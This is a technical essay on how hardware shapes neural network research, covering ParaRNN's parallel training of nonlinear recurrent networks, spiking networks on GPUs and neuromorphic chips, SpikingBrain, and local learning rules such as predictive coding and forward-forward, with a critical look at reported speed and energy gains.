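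K3 also shows how much easier it has become to produce kernels for an unusual layer. Late in the model's development, Moonshot used an early version of it for most of the work on speeding up kernels, and tested it on kernels including those for Kimi Delta Attention.

At its release, K3 trailed the strongest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but consistently beat the other models in Kimi's tests. Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69 recurrent layers and changes only the other 24. A mostly recurrent design can therefore perform close to the frontier, though nobody has trained a pure transformer of the same size on the same data for comparison.

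### Solving a nonlinear recurrence all at once

State-space models avoid the wait by giving up nonlinear updates. Danieli and colleagues found a way to keep them. Their program, ParaRNN, treats the states at all positions as unknowns in one large system of equations. It then solves the system with Newton's method, which replaces a hard equation with a linear approximation, solves that, and repeats from the improved answer. If f is the network's update, so that h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t), the program works as follows:

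1. It guesses every state as if the one before it were zero. This takes a single parallel step.
2. At each position, it applies f to the guess for the previous state and subtracts the guess for the current one. The difference is the error r_t.
3. It calculates the derivative J_t, which measures how much the current state would change if the previous one changed slightly.
4. It finds a correction δ_t for every state from δ_t = J_t δ_(t−1) + r_t, adds the corrections to the guesses, and returns to step 2.

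The equation in step 4 has the same form as a state-space model, with J_t in place of A_t and r_t in place of b_t, so a parallel scan can solve it.

For example, a recurrent network might use the update h_t = tanh(h_(t−1) + x_t), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If h_0 is 0 and x_t is 0.5 at three tokens in a row, computing the states one at a time gives a third state of 0.847. ParaRNN starts with a guess of 0.462 for that state. Its first iteration changes the guess to 0.871, and its second changes it to 0.847.

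In principle, Newton's method could need one iteration per token, which would be slower than working step by step. Danieli and colleagues found that three iterations were enough for their versions of the GRU and LSTM, before and after training. For 4,096 tokens, a scan takes 12 rounds, so three iterations take 36 rounds instead of 4,096 steps. The backward pass needs only one more scan, because backpropagation through a recurrence is already linear.

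The parallel method finishes sooner than a step-by-step program, even though it does much more arithmetic, because the chip does so much of it at once. Each round merges steps at almost every position, so 36 rounds of the simplest scan come to about 135,000 merges. ParaRNN's kernel reduces this somewhat by handling small groups of neighboring tokens in order, but it still does much more arithmetic than a step-by-step program would.

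ParaRNN ran up to 665 times as fast as the same networks working step by step. Step-by-step execution is the slowest baseline available, so the comparison with Mamba is more useful. On an A100 with texts of 512 tokens, the GRU's forward pass was 2.6 times as fast as Mamba's and the LSTM's was 1.5 times as fast. These speeds required a single CUDA kernel for the whole calculation. When PyTorch calculated the derivatives and a CUDA kernel did only the scan, the GRU was 1.2 times as fast as Mamba and the LSTM half as fast. The single kernel made the networks 2 to 3 times as fast, which is in the range estimated earlier for unusual operations that lack tuned software.

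The researchers then trained language models of four sizes. The table gives their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Weights | Transformer | GRU | LSTM | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 17.00 | 18.56 | 18.40 | 16.49 |
| 1.4 billion | 12.90 | 13.20 | 13.11 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.92 | 10.87 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.19 | 9.16 | 8.62 |

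The GRU and LSTM started behind the transformer and overtook it as the models grew. At 7 billion weights, a training step took 520 milliseconds for the transformer, 613 for the GRU (18% longer) and 715 for the LSTM (38% longer). These slowdowns are small compared with the 37-fold slowdown from processing the sequence one step at a time.

The evidence has gaps, though. The models trained on texts of only 2,048 tokens, too short to show the weakness of a fixed-size state. The largest trained on 138 billion tokens, about a fortieth as many as Olmo Hybrid. All of them scored 23% to 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so those scores don't show which model is better.

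### What recurrence gave up

Mamba-2 had the lowest perplexity at every size, although its update is linear. This bears on the hardware lottery because the update was made linear to suit the chip. If nonlinear updates were a large advantage for language, the GRU and LSTM should have outperformed Mamba-2 once they could train in parallel. They did do better on small artificial tasks. A single layer of either solved parity perfectly, while one layer of a transformer or Mamba-2 was close to guessing. Linearity therefore made some problems harder but seems to have hurt performance on ordinary text only slightly.

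This doesn't settle the question for recurrent networks in general, because ParaRNN also restricts the network. In the original GRU, every number in the state can influence every other at the next step. ParaRNN makes the state weights diagonal, which turns one network with a state of 4,096 numbers into 4,096 separate networks with a state of one number each. With full matrices, the derivatives for one text of 4,096 tokens would take about 137 gigabytes per layer, more than an H100's memory. Nobody has yet trained a fully connected nonlinear recurrent network at this scale, so it could still be better.

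The researchers also limited the size of the state weights in their language models to keep the numbers from overflowing on long texts. A similar limit stopped the networks from learning the parity task, so the researchers removed it for that task. They warn that three iterations may not be enough for other designs and point to research linking fast convergence to stable dynamics. A network in which small changes to the state grow over time would probably need more iterations and lose part of the speedup.

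Recurrent layers alone do about as well as a transformer of similar size, or slightly better, on general language tests, but they are worse at looking things up. Models that combine recurrent layers with attention beat the transformer in the one closely matched large test and use far less memory when writing long texts. Chips had once put recurrent networks at a disadvantage, and these gains required new mathematics and new kernels but no new hardware.

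The recurrent designs that succeeded are only loosely brain-like. Brain circuits contain loops between many cells and between regions, whereas these models mostly loop within one layer, and in the diagonal designs each number feeds back only into itself. All of them are trained by backpropagation, and their weights stay fixed afterward. Gated DeltaNet comes closest to brain-like learning because each layer corrects its table while reading, using an error it can compute locally, but the model discards the table at the end of the text.

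Most units in these recurrent layers are also active at every token and pass on continuous numbers. Newton's method depends on this smoothness because it needs a derivative at every step. A spiking unit doesn't have a useful derivative because its output jumps between zero and a full pulse.

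## What spiking networks cost on ordinary GPUs

Most of a spiking network's units are silent at any moment, as in a sparse network, and each unit carries a state from one time step to the next, as in a recurrent network. Both traits make it hard to run. Its units also send only spikes, which ordinary backpropagation can't handle. Researchers accept these difficulties mainly because they hope to save energy, since a chip that worked only when a spike arrived could leave most of its circuits idle. An ordinary GPU can't do this, and it does more work for a spiking network than for a conventional one.

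### A unit that leaks and fires

The most common spiking unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire unit. It stores one number, the potential, which rises with incoming spikes and leaks away between them. When the potential reaches a threshold, the unit sends a spike and its potential drops. Chen and Yang (2026), in *SpikON*, split one time step into three parts:

u_t = β v_(t−1) + w · s_t

o_t = 1 if u_t ≥ θ, otherwise 0

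v_t = u_t − θ o_t

Here s_t is the list of incoming spikes, w holds the weights, and β is the share of the old potential that remains after the leak. The unit compares its new potential u_t with the threshold θ, sends the output o_t, and keeps v_t for the next step.

Suppose β is 0.9, θ is 1 and the input adds 0.4 at every step. The potential goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.084, the unit fires, and 0.084 remains. Three steps later it fires again. A stronger input makes it fire more often, so the network has to run for several steps before the spikes represent the input with any precision. A conventional network processes an image in one pass, whereas Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used four steps for all eight models they trained on small images in *STEP*, a test platform for spiking transformers.

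### Training through time

Backpropagation multiplies each error signal by the slope of the unit's output. For a spiking unit that slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so the error signal becomes zero too. The usual workaround, a surrogate gradient, keeps real spikes when the network runs forward but replaces the true slope with an invented one during backpropagation. Chen and Yang use a triangle that peaks at the threshold and falls to zero on either side, so a unit that just missed its threshold still receives a correction.

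The program also has to work out how earlier steps affected later ones. Backpropagation through time treats the time steps as a chain of copies of the network and sends the error back through all of them. To do this, it has to store the potentials and spikes from every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Shen and colleagues trained eight models on GPUs with 40 gigabytes of memory. Seven used batches of 128 images, but SGLFormer needed so much memory that they cut its batch to 16.

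Online training methods ignore the error that passes between time steps, so the program can compute each step's weight changes immediately and then discard the stored values. This saves memory, but the GPU still has to run every step. On recordings of hand gestures, Chen and Yang needed 156 seconds per pass through the training data with 20 steps and 81 seconds with 10. Accuracy was 97.2% with 20 steps and 97.6% with 10, so the extra steps did not improve accuracy.

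Online methods are also meant to learn from one example at a time, but deep networks usually rely on batch normalization, which rescales the activity of units using averages over a batch. With one image per batch, a network that used batch normalization reached only 74.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images. Rescaling the weights instead raised accuracy to 92.5%, but on average across four datasets that method took twice as long as a network with no rescaling.

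SpikON replaces the rescaling with two steps that need less computation. It learns a separate threshold for each time step, and it subtracts the mean from the weights and multiplies them by a learned factor. On an NVIDIA A40, a data-center GPU, this cut the time per pass through CIFAR-10 from 2,048 to 1,396 seconds, with an accuracy of 92.2%. On the GPU in Apple's M4 chip, the new algorithm alone trained networks 1.7 times faster and did 1.9 times as much training per joule. Chen and Yang also designed a dedicated chip that was 7.2 times faster than the M4's GPU in simulation.

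The 1.7-fold gain came from software on an existing GPU, so spiking networks had been slow partly because of methods researchers borrowed from conventional networks. Even with this gain, the A40 processed only about 36 small images per second. Much of this slowness is probably due to training on one image at a time, which gives the GPU little to do in parallel.

### Four dense passes instead of one

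At each time step, the GPU multiplies the weights by a table of spikes. The spikes are only zeros and ones, but standard kernels store them as ordinary numbers and do every multiplication, including those by zero. A Tensor Core does a multiplication and an addition together, so multiplying by 1 saves no time.

Skipping the zeros doesn't help either at typical firing rates. If 20% of the units fire at each step, 80% of the entries are zero, but the best sparse kernels need roughly 95% zeros to help with large batches.

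With four time steps, the GPU therefore makes four dense passes where a conventional network needs one. It does four multiply-adds, or 8 FLOPs, for each connection. On average, only 0.8 additions are useful, since the input unit fires in 20% of the steps. Counting only useful operations, the hardware penalty is 10 even if the GPU always runs at peak speed.

Much of the extra work is also repetitive. For still images, the network receives the same picture at every step. Chen and Yang found that in one of their networks, spike patterns at neighboring steps had a similarity above 0.8 in every layer, where 1 means identical. The GPU can't easily use this overlap, because processing only the few changed spikes brings back the problem of scattered entries.

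### The energy estimate and what it omits

Papers on spiking networks often estimate energy by counting arithmetic operations. A conventional network does one multiply-add per connection. A spiking network needs an addition only when the input unit fires, and no multiplication, because a weight times 1 is the weight itself. The usual figures, for 32-bit numbers on an older 45-nanometer chip, are 4.6 picojoules for a multiply-add and 0.9 for an addition. With 4 time steps and 20% firing, the energy per connection is:

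conventional: 1 × 4.6 = 4.6 picojoules

spiking: 4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72 picojoules

On paper, the spiking network uses about 6.4 times less energy than the conventional network. But on a GPU that does all four dense multiply-adds, it would use 4 × 4.6 = 18.4 picojoules, calculated the same way, which is four times as much as the conventional network.

The comparison also assumes a number format for the conventional network that uses more energy than necessary. Engineers often quantize a trained network, storing its numbers with fewer bits. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists 0.23 picojoules for an 8-bit multiply-add on the same kind of chip. A quantized conventional network would therefore use about a third of the energy of the spiking network in the example. If the spiking network also had 8-bit weights, each addition would use about 0.03 picojoules, and the spiking network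 would again use less energy, by a factor of almost 10.

Most of that lead disappears once the estimate includes memory. Chen and Yang's simulation assumes that moving data from main memory takes 5.7 picojoules per bit, so fetching one 8-bit weight takes about 46 picojoules, 200 times as much as the multiply-add. If the chip fetches a weight each time it uses it, the conventional network needs 45.8 picojoules per connection and the spiking one 36.5, only 20% less. Batching and on-chip memory reduce these fetches for both networks. However, a chip running the spiking network also has to read and write every unit's potential at each step, whether or not the unit fires.

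Shen and colleagues built an energy model that includes firing rates, bit width and memory access. They concluded that quantized conventional networks may be at least as efficient as spiking transformers. An energy claim for a spiking network therefore means little unless it compares the network with a quantized conventional one and counts memory traffic. Measurements on real chips are better still.

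### Measurements on SpiNNaker2

Neuromorphic chips, designed to run spiking or other brain-like networks, address the memory problem by placing memory beside the arithmetic units. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one from Dresden and Manchester. It has 152 small processors, each with 128 kilobytes of its own memory. When a spike arrives, a processor looks up which of its units the spike reaches and adds the matching weights to their inputs. The processors sleep between time steps, when the whole chip draws about 0.24 watts.

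This memory totals about 20 megabytes, barely enough for one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs at 8 bits per weight. Larger networks need external memory, which supplies at most 6.4 gigabytes per second, compared with 1,008 on an RTX 4090.

SpiNNaker2 is therefore poor at the work GPUs do best. In one test, it took 24.5 milliseconds and 17.1 millijoules to multiply a matrix with 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs by 512 vectors. An A100 GPU took 0.034 milliseconds and 4.2 millijoules, so it was about 720 times faster and used a quarter of the energy. With only a few vectors, SpiNNaker2 used less energy than the A100, 0.76 against 2.6 millijoules. This comparison is only approximate because the A100's software required at least 17 vectors and SpiNNaker2's works in multiples of 4.

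A fairer test of the chip's purpose is training a spiking network with e-prop, a learning rule that Bellec and colleagues published in 2020. E-prop avoids sending errors backward through time. Each connection keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of how its recent input spikes could have affected the receiving unit. At each step, the unit also gets a learning signal that depends on the current error in the network's output. The rule is

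weight change = −learning rate × sum over time steps of (learning signal × eligibility trace)

A connection needs no stored history beyond its trace, so a chip can update it with data held nearby.

Scholze and colleagues used e-prop to train a recurrent spiking network to recognize spoken keywords, and compared the chip with an NVIDIA V100 GPU.

| | V100 | SpiNNaker2 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 100 | 1 |
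| Training time | 1 hour 58 minutes | 500 hours |
| Energy, idle power scaled to the share of the chip in use | 419 kJ | 52 kJ |
| Energy, full idle power | 646 kJ | 525 kJ |

The last row follows from the paper's power figures. The headline result is an 8-fold energy saving, but it counts power for only the 7.9% of SpiNNaker2's processors that the network used. Counting the full idle power of both chips reduces the saving to about 1.2-fold. The 8-fold figure would be right if other jobs filled the rest of the chip. Training also took about 250 times longer on SpiNNaker2, nearly three weeks instead of two hours. Scholze and colleagues expect a large speedup from keeping the training data in the chip's external memory and processing several examples in parallel, as another team did with a different learning rule.

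That other rule, EventProp, sends error signals through the network as events. SpiNNaker2 used 31% as much energy per training step as an RTX 4070, a consumer GPU. In a third test, the chip ran a small language model whose units communicate only when their state crosses a threshold. It used 0.065 joules per run, against 1.19 joules on an A100, but took 8 times as long. The A100 processed one text at a time here, which leaves most of a large GPU idle.

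The largest reported gain comes from a much smaller simulation. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Nourse and Quinn (2026) built a possible robot controller from a ring of spiking units, only one of which is active at a time. Each time step took 5 to 12 microseconds on SpiNNaker2 and 2,400 microseconds on an RTX 4070 GPU. Over 150 steps, SpiNNaker2 used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules, compared with 15 to 18 joules for the GPU and 2.1 to 2.6 joules for an ordinary CPU.

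The energy gap of more than 10,000 times is a poor measure of the GPU's arithmetic. The GPU's time per step barely changed as the ring grew from 4 to 512 units, so starting each operation probably took most of the 2.4 milliseconds. Nourse and Quinn acknowledge that they did not fully optimize the code for the CPU and GPU. Their figures also exclude setup, and loading the network onto SpiNNaker2 and reading the results back used 10 to 100 times more energy than the same work on the other machines. For a robot that runs one small network for hours, the setup energy matters little and the neuromorphic chip looks like the better choice.

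### SpikingBrain, a spiking model built for GPUs

SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the chip company MetaX, avoids the four passes by removing time from the calculation. Pan and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-7B, an already trained conventional transformer with 7 billion weights, and kept most of what that model had learned.

Pan and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model replaces half of the attention layers with linear attention, a recurrent design related to state-space models. The other half look back only about 4,000 tokens. The larger, 76-billion-weight model turns the original feed-forward blocks into a mixture of experts and keeps full attention in four layers. They trained both on hundreds of MetaX GPUs, using about 150 billion additional tokens, roughly 2% of what they say training such a model from scratch requires. During training, the smaller model ran at 23.4%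 of the MetaX chips' peak speed, compared with 25.8% on NVIDIA's A800, so the design runs about as efficiently on both brands of GPU.

A separate step added the spikes and took about an hour and a half on one GPU for the smaller model. The program divides each activation by a threshold and rounds to the nearest whole number. The threshold is the average size of the activations divided by 3, so an activation of average size becomes 3. The program treats the result as a spike count, which a neuromorphic chip could expand into spikes. A count of 5, which is 101 in binary, would become one spike worth 1 and another worth 4, with a silent step between them.

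On a GPU, the program never expands the spike count into separate spikes. It multiplies the integer count by 8-bit weights with standard kernels, so the model is in practice a quantized network. Pan and colleagues also removed the leak, so a unit's potential doesn't carry information from one token to the next. These choices suit the GPU, but they give up the spike timing that distinguishes a spiking network from a conventional one.

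The main accuracy results come from versions without spikes. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the smaller model scored 65.8%, compared with 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The larger model scored 73.6%, compared with 75.3% for Qwen in the same test setup. Adding the spike counts and 8-bit weights lowered the average score across seven tests by 1.2 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger one.

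Pan and colleagues separated the effects by converting a smaller transformer, Qwen3-1.7B, with each change on its own and in combination. The new attention layers cut the time to read 128,000 tokens and produce the first new one from 12.6 to 4.7 seconds, but also lowered the MMLU score from 61.8% to 56.1%. Spike coding alone left the score almost unchanged, at 61.2%, and adding it did not change the time on a GPU.

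The successor, *SpikingBrain2.0*, has the same division of labor. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-4B into a model with 5 billion weights, using only 14 billion tokens of further training before fine-tuning. Of the new model's 36 layers, 26 use linear attention, 9 use an attention method that reads only the most relevant blocks of the text, and 1 keeps full attention. The model averaged 66.3% on eight standard tests, compared with 69.6% for the Qwen3-4B base model. The table groups the main efficiency claims for both generations by what produced them. Speed means the time to the first new token, relative to the original transformer unless the table says otherwise.

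| Model | Gain | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain 7B | 26.5 times faster at 1 million tokens | Attention | Measured on 32 H100s |
| SpikingBrain 7B | Over 100 times faster at 4 million tokens | Attention | Extrapolated time for the transformer |
| SpikingBrain 7B | 43 times less energy per multiply-add than with 16-bit numbers | Spikes and 8-bit weights | Calculated |
| SpikingBrain 2.0 | 10.1 times faster at 4 million tokens | Attention | Measured on 32 H100s |
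| SpikingBrain 2.0 | 2.5 times faster at 250,000 tokens than its own 16-bit version | 8-bit floating-point numbers | Measured on 2 H100s |
| SpikingBrain 2.0 | 46.5% less power than an 8-bit circuit | Spikes | Simulated circuit |

Every measured gain in the table comes from attention or a smaller number format, and a model without spikes could use both. SpikingBrain 2.0 notes that neuromorphic hardware isn't yet widely available and presents a separate version for GPUs that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers.

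The 43-fold energy figure combines the savings from quantization and from spikes. Pan and colleagues multiply an average of 1.13 spikes per activation by 0.03 picojoules per addition to get 0.034 picojoules. A 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.23, so quantization alone accounts for a factor of about 6.5. Spikes account for the remaining factor of about 6.8, but only if the chip uses no extra energy to handle them.

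Pan and colleagues list several overheads that this calculation leaves out, including the circuits that detect and route spikes. Memory is probably the largest obstacle. Only 18.4% of the activations produce no spikes, so a chip could skip at most that share of the weight fetches. Memory also delivers weights in blocks, so fetching one needed weight also fetches the rest of its block. A chip that kept all the weights beside its arithmetic units would avoid much of this overhead, but for a model of this size it would need several gigabytes of on-chip memory, hundreds of times what SpiNNaker2 has.

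Pan and colleagues give a more realistic estimate for the arithmetic in SpikingBrain 2.0. They designed a spiking circuit and a conventional 8-bit one, then estimated their size and power with chip-design software. The spiking circuit took up 70.6% less area and drew 317 milliwatts, against 593 for the conventional one. However, it receives each activation as a sequence of seven steps. If the conventional circuit processes a whole 8-bit number in each clock cycle, the spiking one would take seven times as long to finish the same multiplication and, at 53% of the power, would use about 3.7 times as much energy.

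## What local learning rules cost on ordinary GPUs

E-prop, which researchers used to train a spiking network on SpiNNaker2, is one of several local learning rules proposed as replacements for backpropagation. Most work on these rules uses ordinary GPUs and conventional networks, with dense layers and units that exchange continuous numbers. The programs also combine the weight changes for a whole batch before applying them, so every example uses the same weights and batching still works. This avoids most of the mismatches with GPUs in the earlier cases, but local rules still train networks more slowly than backpropagation, less accurately, or both.

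### What backpropagation requires

In a network with L layers, backpropagation works as follows:

a_l = W_l f(a_(l−1))

d_L = y − a_L

d_l = f′(a_l) × W_(l+1)ᵀ d_(l+1)

change in W_l = η × d_l × f(a_(l−1))

The first line computes the activities a_l of each layer from the layer below, using the weights W_l and the activation function f. The second compares the output with the correct answer y. The third passes the error down one layer at a time, using f′, the slope of f, and Wᵀ, the weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The last changes each weight in proportion to the error of the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit, scaled by the learning rate η.

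A program that trains a network with backpropagation has to keep each layer's activities in memory until the errors return to that layer, and it can't adjust the first layer until the errors have passed through all the others. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) attributes much of backpropagation's memory and energy use to these requirements.

They are also why researchers widely doubt that the brain uses backpropagation. *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (Seely and Gould, 2026) points out that backpropagation requires error signals that match the network's forward activities, followed by weight changes in a precisely timed sequence. It also needs symmetric weights, because errors travel back through the same weights that carried the activities forward. A connection between brain cells mostly carries signals one way, and a return connection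 has no obvious reason to have the same strength. These objections apply to exact backpropagation, so the brain may still approximate it.

A GPU can run backpropagation with little difficulty. It reads the same weight matrix from memory for the forward and backward passes, and a program can discard some activations and recompute them later if memory runs short.

### How predictive coding works

Predictive coding began as a theory of the retina and was later extended to the cortex. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its own signals and works to reduce the errors. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz used it to train conventional networks.

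Each layer has activities x_l that can differ from what the layer below predicts. The difference is a local error:

e_l = x_l − W_l f(x_(l−1))

The network's "energy" is half the sum of all the squared errors. For each batch, training has four steps:

1. The program runs the input forward, so each layer starts exactly at its predicted value and all errors are zero.
2. It fixes the output layer at the right answer, which creates an error there.
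3. It adjusts the activities of all the other layers a little at a time to reduce the energy, with a step size α: change in x_l = α × (−e_l + f′(x_l) × W_(l+1)ᵀ e_(l+1)). It repeats this T times, a process called settling.
4. It changes the weights: change in W_l = η × e_l × f(x_(l−1)).

A layer needs only its own error and the error of the layer above, so both updates are local. However, the standard version still sends errors back through Wᵀ, so it needs symmetric weights. Seely and Gould cite relaxed variants that remove this requirement.

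In a network with one hidden unit, two weights of 1, no activation function, an input of 1 and a target output of 2, the hidden unit starts at 1 and the output error is 1. With α = 0.1, the hidden unit moves to 1.1, then 1.18, then 1.244, and eventually settles at 1.5. The error is then 0.5 in each layer, and the weights change by 0.5η and 0.75η. Backpropagation would leave the hidden unit at 1 and change both weights by η.

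Once the activities stop changing, the two terms in step 3 cancel and e_l = f′(x_l) × W_(l+1)ᵀ e_(l+1). This is backpropagation's error equation with the settled activities instead of the original ones. Supporters argue that adjusting activities before weights reduces interference between training examples, so the difference might be useful.

### The cost of settling

Each settling step in predictive coding multiplies by all L weight matrices about twice, once to make predictions and once to send errors back, so T steps take about 2LT matrix multiplications. Backpropagation takes 2L − 1, which means predictive coding needs about T times as many. Computing the weight changes adds L multiplications to both methods, which lowers the ratio to about two thirds of T when T is large.

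T also has to grow with the depth of the network. An error moves down one layer per step, so in a network of L layers it takes about L steps to reach the first. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical T at about 5L. With 15 layers and 75 steps, predictive coding needs 2,250 multiplications before the weight updates, about 78 times the 29 that backpropagation needs.

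Supporters reply that all layers can update at the same time. If so, Pinchetti and colleagues count 2T sequential multiplications, or 150 in this example, about five times backpropagation's 29. Even at T = L, the forward run in step 1 raises the total to 3L, about 1.5 times backpropagation's count.

The assumption rarely holds on a GPU. If one layer's multiplication already keeps the arithmetic units busy, running 15 layers at once makes each of them take about 15 times longer. Parallel updates help only if a single layer leaves part of the chip idle, as happens with a very small layer or batch. Pinchetti and colleagues also note that current libraries don't run independent layers in parallel efficiently, so in practice the running time grows with the square of L.

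To settle in fewer steps, they group training images by class and start each new batch from the average settled activities of the previous images in that class. This cut sequential multiplications by up to a factor of five compared with standard predictive coding. They conclude that the method's efficiency is now comparable to backpropagation's, but their count of multiplications assumes perfect parallelism, which they say GPUs lack.

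### Training times on an H100

In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) timed both methods on an H100, measuring seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images) for convolutional networks of increasing depth.

| Layers | Images | T | Backpropagation | Predictive coding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 1.16 | 2.59 | 2.2 |
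| 7 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 1.29 | 3.75 | 2.9 |
| 10 | CIFAR-100 | 10 | 2.03 | 10.38 | 5.1 |
| 15 | Tiny ImageNet | 15 | 9.40 | 79.61 | 8.5 |

The ratio grows with depth, as the derivation predicts, and the measured values are about 60–85% of the estimated two thirds of T. The best T was always equal to or slightly larger than the number of layers, L, but Qi and colleagues tested no values below L.

They attribute much of the slowdown to their software library, which could not update the layers in parallel. This is probably only part of the explanation. A convolutional layer reuses its weights across each image, so a batch of 128 small images supplies far more vectors than an H100 needs to reach its peak speed. A large layer should therefore leave little of the chip idle, which makes the hardware penalty of predictive coding low. The GPU runs each multiplication efficiently, but the method needs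 many more of them.

Standard predictive coding also lost accuracy with depth. On CIFAR-10, it scored 88.0% with 5 layers and 72.8% with 10, while backpropagation scored 89.4% and 92.2%. Its errors were concentrated near the output and were several orders of magnitude smaller in the early layers.

Qi and colleagues amplified the error when it first reached each layer, and calculated the weight changes from the predictions made before the network settled. With an adapted form of batch normalization, the results were about the same as backpropagation's. The 10-layer network scored 93.3% (backpropagation scored 92.7%), and the 15-layer network scored 53.0% on Tiny ImageNet (backpropagation scored 53.2%). These changes barely affected the training time, but the program had to store the original predictions, which made the method less local.

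### ePC: a version that suits GPUs

*ePC* (Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues, 2026; first posted in May 2025) traces the weak signals to the step size, α. Each time an error moves down a layer, the program multiplies it by α. With α = 0.1, the first signal to arrive eight layers below the output is about 10⁻⁸ of its original size, and adding a number that small to an activity near 1 changes nothing in standard 4-byte arithmetic. The signal has to build up over many steps before it registers. Deep nonlinear networks needed more than 100,000 steps to settle properly.

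Their version, error-based predictive coding or ePC, treats the errors as the quantities to adjust and calculates the activities from them:

1. The program sets every error to zero.
2. It runs the input forward and adds each layer's error to its prediction, so x_l = W_l f(x_(l−1)) + e_l.
3. It uses an ordinary backward pass to find how each error affects the output, and adjusts all the errors at once.
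4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, then changes the weights with the same local rule as before.

Goemaere and colleagues proved that both versions have the same settled states. On a 20-layer linear network, ePC settled more than 100 times faster, although each step took 5–20% longer. It also worked with deeper networks. With the 18-layer ResNet-18, ePC scored 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and backpropagation 92.4%, while an earlier study had reported 53.7% for standard predictive coding. ePC still trailed backpropagation in some tests, such as CIFAR-100 with a 9-layer network, where it scored 61.4% against 66.3%.

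ePC is fast because it brings back the backward pass that predictive coding was meant to avoid. One settling step costs about as much as one complete step of backpropagation. With T = 1 the two methods are mathematically equivalent, so ePC can match backpropagation's speed only by becoming backpropagation. Goemaere and colleagues call predictive coding a prime example of the hardware lottery, but they also report that their best settings were consistently close to backpropagation.

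### The largest networks so far

Innocenti's thesis describes the first stable training of predictive coding networks with more than 100 layers, on simple classification tasks. Seely and Gould then gave each layer a running total of its past errors, which feeds back into the layer's activities. Their method matched backpropagation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, at depths of up to 128 layers. It took two steps per layer for each weight change, so the deepest network needed 256 steps. In linear networks, the method settles on exactly the same weight changes as backpropagation.

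Researchers have also shortened the path that errors travel. Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026), in *SpatialPC*, proved that if N groups of units lie on a flat grid and communicate only with their neighbors, any local rule needs on the order of √N rounds before all of them can learn from the output. They found a layout that nearly reaches this limit. With 65,536 groups, the farthest group is 65,535 steps from the output in a chain, but 258 steps away by the shortest route in their grid, which still contains a path of 65,535 steps for the computation itself.

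Prada and colleagues trained only a much smaller grid, with 256 groups and 32 rounds. It scored 97.6% on MNIST, the same as a 128-layer network trained with backpropagation. But a signal can take at most 31 steps in 32 rounds, so the result doesn't show that the grid can replace a computation 255 steps long. The layout also saves only waiting time, since 32 rounds still take 32 times the arithmetic of one forward run.

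Prada and colleagues' list of the largest results as of October 2026 consists of residual networks with 1,000 layers and a VGG network trained on ImageNet. VGG is a convolutional design from 2014. The list includes no language model.

### Forward-forward

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. It does without settling, a backward pass through the network and symmetric weights. Each layer learns to distinguish real examples from false ones:

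1. The program writes a label into each image. The right label makes a positive example and a wrong label makes a negative one.
2. The first layer computes its activities, and the program calculates their "goodness" g, the average of their squares.
3. The program changes this layer's weights to reduce log(1 + exp(−s × (g − θ))), where s is 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and θ is a threshold.
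4. It rescales the activities, so that the next layer can't simply read off the goodness, and repeats steps 2 and 3 for that layer.

If the threshold θ is 2 and the goodness g is 3, the loss is 0.31 for a positive example and 1.31 for a negative one. Training therefore raises the goodness of positive examples and lowers that of negative ones. To classify a new image, the network can try each label and choose the one with the highest total goodness.

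The original Forward-Forward algorithm reached about 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) built a much stronger convolutional version that needs no negative examples because each layer is trained to identify the class directly. It reached 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and 67.3% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. Chen then trained the same network using backpropagation, with the same settings and an extra output at every layer. This version scored 93.7% and 73.2%, a lead of 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 points on CIFAR-100.

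On artificial data, Chen had found the opposite. Chen used a small random network to label made-up inputs and varied the number of classes. Forward-forward was 0.2 points behind the matched backpropagation network with 5 classes and 2.0 points ahead with 50. On real images, more classes also mean finer distinctions, which the artificial task doesn't reproduce. To test whether this explains the difference, Chen used the same CIFAR-100 images with either 20 broad labels or 100 fine ones. Forward-forward trailed by 8.0 points with the broad labels and 11.4 with the fine ones, but the networks had not finished training, so this result is only suggestive.

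Chen also found that the method's accuracy was limited on larger images. It reached 49.4% on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, while a larger backpropagation network that learned its features without labels reached 75.6%. A newer forward-forward method in Chen's comparison reached 73.0% with a different network. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the best result in the comparison is 51.6%.

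Unlike predictive coding, forward-forward runs about as fast as backpropagation. In a test on small images, it processed 1,726 images per second, compared with 1,586 for backpropagation, and used 3.4% less memory. Its theoretical advantage is that memory use shouldn't grow with depth, because the program can discard each layer's activities as soon as that layer has learned.

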